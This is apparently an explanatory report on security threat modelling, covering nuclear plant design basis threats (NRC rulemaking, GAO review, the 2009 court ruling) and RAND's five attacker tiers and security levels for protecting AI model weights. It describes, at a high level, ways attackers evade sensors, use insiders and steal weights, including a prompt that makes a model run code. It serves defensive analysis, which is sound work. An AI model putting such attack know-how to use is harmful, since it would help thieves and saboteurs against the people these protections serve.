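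Simulations range from tabletop models to computer-simulated combat. They can include tactics that an analysis of a single path leaves out, such as a diversion at the main gate or a team that splits in two. Operators can also test their guards in live exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks the site within the limits of the DBT.

The formula for interruption is valid only if the sensors fail independently. A power cut or a hacked alarm network can disable all of them at once. If there is a one in ten chance that the attackers have disabled the whole network, the institute's 0.90 falls to 0.81, and adding sensors to the same network could not raise it above 0.90. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, examined ways to include computer systems in these probabilities, because sites increasingly rely on computers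 for physical security.

Small timing errors can also have large effects. In one Sandia National Laboratories example, the fence alarm leaves guards 290 seconds to stop attackers with explosives, and they need 240. If a jammed gate delays them by a minute, the probability of interruption drops from 0.5 to zero. In another Sandia example, the probability is 0.6 for response times of four to six minutes and zero at seven. Ozkutuk (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, used repeated random simulation to assess many paths, with critical detection points that can move. This gives a more realistic picture than a single score, though it still depends on good data about barriers and guards.

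### Insiders

The method is least useful against an insider who acts alone. The smugglers' material handler has permission to enter the vault, so the probability of interruption is close to zero. The handler might also take a few grams at a time over many months, leaving no single attack for the guards to interrupt.

Analysts therefore assess insiders separately. Sandia National Laboratories taught a manual method in which analysts use worksheets to work out what each kind of employee could do and which measures might catch them. The IAEA gives a large role to nuclear material accounting, which includes inventories, measurements and records of every movement. The two-person rule and radiation detectors at exits also help. These measures can reveal a theft that fence sensors would miss, but an inventory may reveal it only after the uranium has gone.

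The IAEA notes that an insider could also move material out of its authorized location for an outside accomplice to collect. At the institute, for example, the handler could leave a container in a workshop by the fence. The analysts would then need to study paths to the workshop, which they may never have considered a target.

### Attackers who adapt

Analysts allow for some adaptation before the attack by assuming that the attackers choose the weakest path. Attackers who change their plans on the way in are harder to allow for. In its 2015 review of the tools that US analysts had developed since the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories noted that developers knew the decisions of attackers and guards were an important problem but did not know how to model them. They relied instead on tasks and responses that the user had written in advance.

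Attackers who understand the critical detection point can take as long as they need to avoid detection before they reach it, because no one is responding yet. After that, they can stop trying to be quiet and move as fast as possible. At the institute, attackers with explosives could spend an hour getting through the fence carefully. If that reduced the chance of detection there from 0.5 to 0.2, the system's effectiveness would fall from 0.40 to 0.16.

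Attackers could also wear down the people who monitor the sensors. If someone shakes the fence every windy night for a month, the operators may learn to ignore that alarm, even though the sensor would still pass its maintenance test.

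## Which attackers must a nuclear plant stop, and which are left to the state?

The calculations for Lagassi's institute all assumed attackers who fit its DBT. If thirty soldiers arrived in armored vehicles, the guards would almost certainly lose, but the institute would still have complied with its DBT because such an attack is beyond the design basis.

The IAEA asks each state to choose a threshold of attacker capability in advance, and the design basis threat (DBT) has to lie below it. The state takes the main responsibility for attackers above the threshold, because an operator may not have the means to stop them. The operator may still have to help against them or limit the damage they do. The state sets the threshold by weighing cost, the effect on operations and other considerations, so two states that agree about the threat can still divide responsibility between state and operator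 differently.

The United States has argued over its own threshold largely in public, in rulemakings, a congressional audit and a lawsuit.

### Enemies of the United States

The US line between attackers that plants must stop and those left to the state is older than the DBT. In the 1960s, some people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a rule (10 CFR 50.13) that exempts operators from protecting their plants against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person.

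The commission argued that nobody could practicably design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons. It also argued that the armed forces existed to deal with the country's enemies and that the whole nation shared the risk of an enemy attack. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1968. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reviewed the history in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

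The rule is easy to apply to a missile strike but harder to apply to a terrorist group, which might count as an enemy of the United States yet attack with rifles that a plant's guards can match.

### From hand-held weapons to truck bombs

The Ninth Circuit dates the first DBT rule to February 1977, while the NRC dates the DBTs in section 73.1 to 1979. The 1977 rule covered sabotage by individuals or groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information.

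In 1993 terrorists set off a vehicle bomb at the World Trade Center, and in a separate incident an intruder drove onto a nuclear plant's site. The NRC responded in 1994 by adding a four-wheel-drive vehicle to the DBT, both as transport for attackers and as a bomb. Operators had to install vehicle barriers.

The nuclear industry objected that the enemy rule exempted it from this requirement. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than defending against a missile. In effect, the NRC was judging the requirement by what an operator could reasonably do about an attack, whoever the attacker was.

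The NRC must by law ensure "adequate protection" of the public. Under a 1987 court ruling, it may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate, but it may for measures that go further. The NRC treated the 1994 changes as prudent measures that went beyond adequate protection, and carried out a cost-benefit analysis.

### The 2003 orders and the GAO's review

The April 2003 order on the DBT was one of several that the NRC issued after the attacks of September 2001. The public knows only its outline, which includes more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Operators had until October 2004 to implement new security plans. The industry estimated that it had spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001.

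In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had decided on the new attacker. The GAO had access to the confidential details and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had been in office at the time.

The NRC's threat staff began with intelligence reports and dropped any capability described there that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they asked who had used the capability, how often, against what kind of target, and how easily others could get it. They also distinguished attacks in stable countries from attacks in countries at war, where terrorists can organize and move equipment more easily.

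The NRC staff chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They had considered a higher number, but thought the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger cell before it struck. The intelligence and law enforcement officials the GAO interviewed had no information that contradicted the NRC's interpretation, though they stressed how uncertain it was.

The GAO called this process "generally logical and well defined", but it identified two problems.

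The NRC staff showed a draft of the design basis threat to stakeholders, including nuclear companies, who argued that some of the listed weapons were too expensive to defend against or belonged to an enemy of the United States. The staff then dropped certain weapons and decided against a larger vehicle bomb. NRC officials told the GAO that further analysis of the intelligence, and of what defenses were reasonable, had led to the changes. The GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence, but did not find that the industry had dictated the changes.

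Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the GAO had documented inappropriate influence. The GAO's evidence does not settle whether inappropriate influence occurred. The same staff judged the intelligence and heard the complaints about cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much each affected their decisions, and perhaps the staff could not either.

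The commissioners removed two weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant, and reduced the weight of equipment and explosives that each attacker could carry. The GAO accepted that commissioners may judge what is reasonable to ask of private guards, but criticized them for having no explicit criteria. NRC officials answered that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

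The GAO recommended that the NRC have a different office collect industry comments and that it write down its criteria. The NRC agreed to the first change. According to the GAO's follow-up, the threat staff now give senior managers their initial assessment before they can help gather feedback, and another branch evaluates that feedback first.

### Congress lists twelve factors

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued over the April 2003 order, arguing that the NRC had unlawfully revised its DBT rule without the proper procedure. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking.

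In 2004 another group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the NRC to assume attackers as capable as those of September 2001. It also asked for "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables set some distance from a plant's critical buildings to protect them from an airliner. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the NRC to revise the DBTs and consider twelve factors. The NRC explained its response to each factor when it published the final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

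| Factor listed by Congress | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Added attacks by several groups through several entry points |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added cyber attack and kept incapacitating agents, which the old rule already covered |
| Several coordinated teams with many members | Added multiple groups, but kept the number of attackers secret |
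| Help from several employees | Removed wording that suggested a single insider |
| Suicide attacks | Added a willingness to "kill or be killed" |
| Water-based and air-based threats | Added boats and waterborne bombs, but left out air attack |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Changed the wording so that the listed weapons are no longer an upper limit |
| Sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added enough knowledge to identify the equipment or places to attack |
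| Fires, especially long ones | Treated fire as a result of an attack and dealt with it in separate orders |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| Emergency planning around plants | Dealt with it outside the DBT |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

The size of the attacking force remained contentious. Several commenters on the draft wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC pointed out that an official US report had described those attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, although the FBI had counted them as one act by four teams. The NRC based its own figure partly on a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones.

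That figure is in confidential documents that describe the attackers in detail. The NRC can update them without a new rulemaking as long as the changes fit the published text. Some critics called this secret rulemaking, and industry commenters also objected that the NRC could make the assumed attacker stronger without the usual public procedure. The NRC answered that the documents were guidance and that only the published rule was legally binding. In practice, a site manager still has to hire enough guards to defeat the number of attackers in the guidance.

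### What private guards can be expected to defeat

The 2007 rule sets the threshold at the largest adversary that a private security force can "reasonably be expected" to defend against. The NRC's reasons were mainly legal and practical. Private guards are not allowed to use the most powerful weapons, so a DBT that only the military could defeat would make no sense. The NRC has no authority to send soldiers to a plant or to turn its guards into federal employees. It also thought that federal guards at a privately run reactor would create two chains of command, which could endanger the reactor during an attack.

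Critics suspected that the word "reasonably" was meant to let the NRC consider cost, which the law did not allow it to do for adequate protection. The NRC denied this. Others pointed out that if guards cannot defeat an attack and the NRC cannot call in the military, the plant may have no effective defense. They wanted a clear boundary between the company's duties and the government's. The NRC considered a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred joint planning with police and federal agencies.

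It also separated the threshold from the 1967 enemy rule. An attack can exceed the DBT without coming from an enemy of the United States, and a group with foreign backing is within the DBT if its capabilities are.

Four of the five commissioners approved the rule outright. In the voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan argued that attackers who exceeded the DBT would not necessarily succeed. The plants employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, or roughly 25 per shift at each, in protected positions behind several barriers. He thought attackers would need several times that number to be confident of winning.

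McGaffigan was right that protection does not suddenly fail once an attack exceeds the DBT. Two extra attackers made the defenses at Lagassi's institute less effective without leaving it helpless. But his argument depends on plants being able to beat the DBT comfortably, and the evidence for that was incomplete. By November 2005 the NRC had staged its new mock attacks at only 20 of 65 sites. The GAO noted that sites had generally done well, but in one exercise it watched, the site's ability to defend even against the DBT was "at best questionable".

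Commissioner Gregory Jaczko approved the rule only in part. He agreed that private companies should not have to form paramilitary forces, but he wanted the DBT to also allow for attacks with several vehicle bombs, which press reports had described overseas, and assaults by forces arriving by air. The NRC's staff had earlier recommended against including airborne infiltration because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. Jaczko wanted the rule to be broad enough for the NRC to respond if intelligence ever showed otherwise, though he did not claim that it already did.

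He also wanted the NRC to publish its criteria for choosing the attackers' characteristics and to define "enemy of the state". For attacks above the threshold, he proposed teams of federal, state and local police who would train at nuclear sites and could defend or retake a plant. This was the most concrete suggestion in the vote for how the state would do its part.

### Aircraft

About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule supported beamhenges or similar barriers against aircraft. The NRC rejected them and left air attack out of the design basis threat. Shooting down an airliner requires military weapons, and plant guards would have little time to confirm that the plane was hostile and get permission to fire. Stopping hijackers was the job of airport security, air marshals and the air force.

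The NRC relied on other measures to limit the damage if a plane got through. Since 2002, it had required operators to plan for the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. It had also studied a limited number of plants in detail and found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

The critics argued that passive barriers, such as beamhenges, could protect the buildings without guards having to shoot at anything. The NRC had required barriers against truck bombs in 1994, and the critics saw no reason not to require them against planes. McGaffigan answered that beamhenges would come at "exorbitant cost" and be almost useless given the existing measures, and that barriers belonged in a different rule. Jaczko agreed to exclude aircraft crashes for existing reactors because of the measures to limit damage, but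 wanted any new plant to be able to withstand one.

### The court's ruling

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued again, and the state of New York joined the case. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 24 July 2009. The court had to decide only whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, which is an easy standard for an agency to meet, and not whether the plants were safe from aircraft.

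The majority found that the "reasonably expected" test was consistent with the NRC's earlier decisions. Guards can fight people who arrive by truck, but a plane is more like a missile, with no surviving crew to fight. Because the NRC had excluded air attack from the DBT for this reason, it did not have to consider passive barriers in the same rulemaking. The 1994 vehicle barriers did not require it to do so either, because the NRC had added them as an extra precaution.

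The judges also accepted that the government's defenses and the measures to limit damage together gave the public adequate protection, which does not legally require zero risk. They saw no evidence that the NRC had secretly considered cost. Congress had told the agency to consider air-based threats, and the agency had done so.

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the test was lawful but dissented on aircraft. Nobody disputed that terrorists might fly an airliner into a plant, he wrote, and according to the studies in the public record, some plants might not withstand the crash. According to one of them, even a light aircraft could cause a meltdown by hitting a control building. The NRC had relied on its own unpublished studies, which it had not shown to the judges even in redacted form, and had not mentioned the public ones.

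Thomas had the stronger argument on whether the agency should explain its decisions, because an agency that cannot publish its own evidence can still say why it rejects public evidence. His case that the plants were unsafe was weaker, because most of the studies he cited dated from 1974 to 2002 and could not have tested the measures that operators adopted later.

Earlier in 2009 the NRC had announced a rule requiring applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs would withstand the crash of a large airliner. It still classified such a crash as beyond the design basis, so guards did not have to prevent one.

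### Weapons material and the Energy Department

The NRC regulates civil sites. The Department of Energy has its own DBT for its facilities, including nuclear weapons sites. The GAO compared the two agencies' DBTs for sabotage and found that the NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous.

One likely reason is that the government owns the weapons sites, so it can assume a stronger attacker there without considering what a private company can reasonably be expected to do. Ownership is a weak justification for the gap, though, since people living near a damaged reactor would suffer the same harm whoever owned it. The Energy Department also has more to protect at some sites, because a thief who took a nuclear weapon or the material for one could cause far more damage than most saboteurs.

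Some civil facilities hold weapons-usable material too. The NRC applies its theft DBT to fuel plants with large amounts of it, and the confidential details differ from those for sabotage. Duke Energy tested plutonium fuel at the Catawba power plant under a 2005 license. The fuel contained enough plutonium to fall under the theft DBT, but each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and was less than 6 percent plutonium. The NRC waived several of the theft requirements because thieves would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a bomb. The Energy Department was responsible for the fuel during transport, and Duke was responsible after delivery.

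Research reactors do not have to meet either DBT, even if they hold the most sensitive quantities of highly enriched uranium. The NRC defended this policy in 2007, arguing that most such reactors have little material and that the material is hard to disperse or handle. Some commenters objected, and the contents of the vault at Lagassi's institute show why.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is rewriting most of its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. Patel (2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*) reported a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing in July 2026. According to gHale (2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), writing in September, the overhaul aims to remove outdated requirements, allow more flexibility and base decisions more on risk. It would apply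 to both existing and new plants. By then, the NRC had proposed nearly all the rules the order calls for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

The order's effect on the DBT is unclear. Section 73.1 in the eCFR still describes the attackers from the 2007 rule, but the NRC scheduled its closed meeting in June 2026 to discuss the sabotage DBT in light of the order. A weaker assumed attacker would reduce operators' costs and leave more attacks to the state. Police and federal agencies would then need to plan for those additional attacks, and the public might not know that responsibility for them had shifted.

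Drones make the line the NRC drew in 2007 harder to justify. As with an airliner, the guards have no crew to fight. But a small drone carries far less explosive, and a net or a stronger roof might be enough to stop it, so an operator could reasonably be expected to defend against it. The NRC noted in 2007 that private guards might gain better means of defense, and that it could then add to the DBT without conflicting with the enemy rule.

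## How are attackers on AI model weights sorted into five tiers?

RAND's public scale for attackers on AI model weights includes how many people each kind of attacker has and how much they can spend, whereas the NRC keeps the number of attackers in its design basis threat secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) presents the RAND scale to give AI developers and policymakers a shared language for threats.

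Each of the scale's five tiers, OC1 to OC5, describes one operation by its people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access to the target.

### Who is in each tier

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Who might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | A hobbyist hacker |
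| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, no access | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
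| OC3: insider threats | An insider | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Significant access to sensitive resources | A disgruntled senior researcher |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine mission |
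| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | One of the few operations that a leading state wants most |

The figures are rough ceilings, so an operation belongs in OC2, for example, if it is about as capable as the one described there or somewhat less capable. The budget covers only the operation itself, not any tools and servers the attackers already had.

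OC1 and OC2 each describe a single person, and each tier from OC3 up has ten times as many people as the one below. The budget per person is about $100,000 in both OC3 and OC4 and $1 million in OC5. An OC4 operation's main advantages over a criminal group are its wider range of skills and its state backing. For example, a government can give the attackers legal cover or intercept communications for them.

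RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. US spy agencies reportedly ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, which is consistent with that estimate, though the size of those operations is not public. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An OC5 operation costing $1 billion over four years would use about 7 percent of that budget each year, so even a leading state could afford only a few.

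### The definition decides the tier

The title of a tier is only an intuitive example of who might be in it, and RAND states that the tier's definition takes precedence over the title. The IAEA treats labels the same way when it describes the attackers in a design basis threat.

A famous criminal gang can therefore fall below OC3. Capable hacking groups fall into OC2 when they run untargeted or low-priority attacks, and even experienced hackers fall into OC1 if they attack everyone at once and hope that something works. An intelligence agency can be in OC4 or OC5, depending on how much its government wants the weights. A company has to judge how much effort its enemies would put into an attack, as well as who they are.

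Each tier also includes the capabilities of every tier below it. An OC4 operation can do anything a criminal group or an insider could, so a company that wants to withstand one also needs to maintain its defenses against amateurs.

The tiers mark thresholds on a continuum, and real attackers will often fall between them. Suppose six professional hackers have five months, $200,000 and infrastructure from earlier attacks. They belong in OC3 because they exceed OC2 in every respect and stay within OC3's limits. A brilliant hacker who works alone for two years with $5,000 is harder to place, because the budget is closer to OC2 and the time is closer to OC4 or OC5. RAND advises readers to choose the tier that fits best and adapt their security where the attacker differs from it.

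*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* avoids this problem by grading six attributes separately: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. This would describe the lone hacker more accurately. But even with only three grades per attribute, there would be 729 combinations, and a company could hardly design a separate level of protection for each. RAND's single scale is less precise but much easier to use in a policy.

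Insiders fit the five tiers least well. They may have no money or hacking skills, yet they share a tier with a team of ten professionals who have $1 million. Nevo and colleagues grouped the two because robust defenses against either would require a similar level of investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

Other researchers have adopted the tiers, sometimes for problems other than protecting model weights. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to describe the criminals in nine models of cyber risk. In one model, an OC1 amateur with up to $1,000 runs email scams against businesses. In another, an OC3 ransomware group demands payments averaging about $100,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the original definitions unchanged in July 2026.

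The attacker tiers are defined more precisely than the security levels meant to stop them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that the OC2 attacker is defined quantitatively, but points out that the matching security level is only supposed to "likely" stop such attackers, with no probability given.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts:

- 8 senior information security staff from frontier AI companies
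- 6 other senior staff from those companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialize in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations
- 2 specialists in insider threats.

Almost half of them worked for the companies that the scale is meant to protect, which is useful for judging what attackers would find there. The six government specialists probably knew the most about state operations, but they were a small minority and may not have been free to share all of it.

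RAND settled on the five tiers in consultation with experts, then drew up a list of attack vectors, which are methods that can bring an attacker closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Most of the list came from the interviews and a review of academic papers, security companies' reports, government documents and news coverage.

RAND listed a vector if it found evidence that someone had used the vector successfully against a real digital system. It also accepted vectors without public evidence if several experts said attackers had used them, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories. The table gives one example from each category, with the scores RAND assigned to the five tiers.

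| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
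| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Using a prompt to make a model run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network with no internet connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
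| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

### What a feasibility score means

A score is an estimate of the chance that one operation from a tier would succeed with that vector. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent.

The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores and then discussed them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore a rough center of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND ignored opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that attackers in a tier could not carry out an attack that some of them had already carried out several times.

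RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security measures. If an attack vector is meant to defeat a particular defense, RAND assumes that the company has that defense too. A frontier developer with better defenses should be harder to break into than the scores suggest.

An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attackers steal the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. Taking over a random office computer with no useful permissions is not a success unless the attackers use it to move closer to the weights.

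The score for a late step already reflects whether the attackers could carry out the steps before it, so multiplying the scores for each step would not give the chance of a complete theft.

The scores also combine ability with willingness. A military takeover of a data center gets a 1 for OC4 and a 2 for OC5. RAND thought a state could seize a building by force without great difficulty, but expected that doing so would do the state great harm and provoke serious retaliation. In a war, that deterrent might disappear even if the state's forces were no more capable than before. Soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of its 2021 coup.

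### What the scores show

The table counts how many of the 38 vectors score above 1 for each tier, and how many get the top score.

| Tier | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 |

The number of feasible attack vectors grows most between OC2 and OC3, before any state is involved. The scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4 between those tiers. In a mixed tier, each attack is scored for the member best suited to it, so OC3 combines the strengths of syndicates, insiders and terrorists. States add fewer new methods, but are much more likely to succeed with the ones criminals already use.

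The price of zero-days helps explain the pattern. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the vendor and the security community, so no update exists to fix it. RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one. The cheapest could use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, and the most expensive would exceed an OC3 group's. Some states get zero-days in bulk. Chinese law requires people who discover such flaws to tell the government before they tell the vendor. Bulk access matters because monitoring software and a few extra layers of defense might stop an attacker with two zero-days, but not one with fifty. RAND scored large-scale access to zero-days at 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

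Even amateurs can carry out some attacks. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, which means that one person with a few days and $1,000 has roughly an even chance of succeeding with it at an average company. The hacking group Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, used social engineering and related methods to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues surveyed 20 experts on threats to AI companies' research secrets. The experts rated several vectors that mostly depend on the defender's mistakes as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees.

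### Attacks that only states are likely to manage

Nevo and colleagues counted eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nine in their table fit that description, perhaps because they left out military takeover, which only rises above 1 at OC5. The other eight are:

- hiding a backdoor in a security product or standard
- working out a model's weights from its answers
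- picking up secrets from a device's electrical, acoustic or other emissions
- defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
- getting an agent hired by the company
- using leverage over the organization.

A company that prepares only for criminals could reasonably give most of these a low priority, but they include some of the most serious threats to a company that expects an attack by a state. For example, getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

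A score of 1 covers anything up to a 20 percent chance of success, so "infeasible" is too strong a word for it. Robbers have broken into a data center in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stolen server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND cites the case as an example of an armed break-in, even though it scores armed break-ins at 1 for criminal groups.

### Where the experts disagreed

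The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical break-ins, spying and supply chain attacks, which fewer attackers attempt and academics study less. They disagreed especially about large-scale access to zero-days and attacks that use a device's emissions.

Experts' opinions on how hard it is to work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND scored this attack at 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Middling scores like these could mean that most experts expected about even odds, or that some expected near-certain success and others near-certain failure. The difference matters to a security team because, in the second case, some experts are badly wrong and further research could move the scores a long way in either direction.

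### One attempt or twenty

Each score describes a single operation, but a company that stores valuable weights may face many. RAND warns that the overall chance of a success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then after n attempts:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose twenty groups each try a method that works 5 percent of the time. Each fails with probability 0.95, so all twenty fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64 percent. The same calculation showed that several unreliable alarms at Lagassi's institute together gave a good chance of detection, but here the repetition helps the attackers.

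| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Every row would score 1, so a security team that sees a 1 in RAND's table can't tell whether twenty attempts would probably all fail or at least one would almost certainly succeed.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. In the extreme case where all twenty groups rely on the same software flaw, they will all fail if the company has already fixed it, so the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 5 percent. But attackers can learn from failure, which raises their chances the next time. The 64 percent is also the chance of completing only one useful step, and the thieves may need several others to reach the weights.

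The correction probably matters most for the lower tiers, because there are many amateurs and criminals and cheap attacks are easy to repeat. Only a few OC5 operations take place at any time, but judging by the scores, a single one would often be enough to steal the weights.

### Why the scores may be too low

RAND gave several reasons its assessment might understate the threat, including secrecy. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The evidence for RAND's list came largely from detected and reported attacks, so it is bound to underrepresent the most skillful ones.

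States may also have methods that outside experts have not thought of. Differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it by then. A list of attack vectors that outside experts compiled in 1980 would have left it out.

New attack methods will also appear, and existing ones will become easier to use. RAND marked seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Its scores date from 2024, and attackers' use of AI may since have made an operation's budget a weaker guide to its capability.

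Cost estimates can also mislead analysts into thinking that only well-funded attackers would use an expensive tool on a particular company. If a state spends $500,000 developing a way to break into a web browser and uses it in ten operations, the cost is only $50,000 per operation. This also affects how to read the tiers, because the $10 million budget for an OC4 operation excludes tools that the state developed earlier.

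RAND also assumed that the attacking state is foreign and wants to avoid notice. A company has much less protection from its own government if that government's intelligence services are willing to use state power at home. They might not need a secret operation if they could send armed officers to the data center.

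## How does an attacker tier become a list of protections?

RAND's scores estimate what each attacker tier could do to an ordinary technology company. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to turn these estimates into protections. Each level is the protection a system needs against the attacker tier with the same number, so a company worried about criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) would aim for SL3.

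### From scores to levels

RAND gathered possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its interviews, then sorted them into security levels. A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that vector, meaning they have more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with it.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Protection starts at |
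|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

The rule sets the score at which an attack method requires a protective measure, but not how strong that measure should be, so a score of 2 requires a measure just as a score of 5 does. A method that works 15 percent of the time for a lone professional scores 1 and adds no measure to SL2, even if many professionals try it.

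RAND revised the levels with its experts over several rounds to account for how measures work together and for the need for a backup when one fails. Some measures are not at the level the rule would give them. For example, amateurs have some chance of finding a stray copy of the weights, but the requirement to track copies across the company's network begins only at SL2.

The scores also assume that the victim already has roughly SL1 protection, and an amateur still has about an even chance of tricking its staff. RAND nevertheless describes SL1 as likely to thwart amateurs, which can also be true because tricking an employee is only one step toward the weights. But RAND calls SL1 insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers.

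### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives RAND's claim for each level and a few of the measures that level adds.

| Level | RAND's claim | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | Encrypted weights, multifactor authentication, a security review by the company's own team every year |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, hardware security keys, a break-in test by an outside firm |
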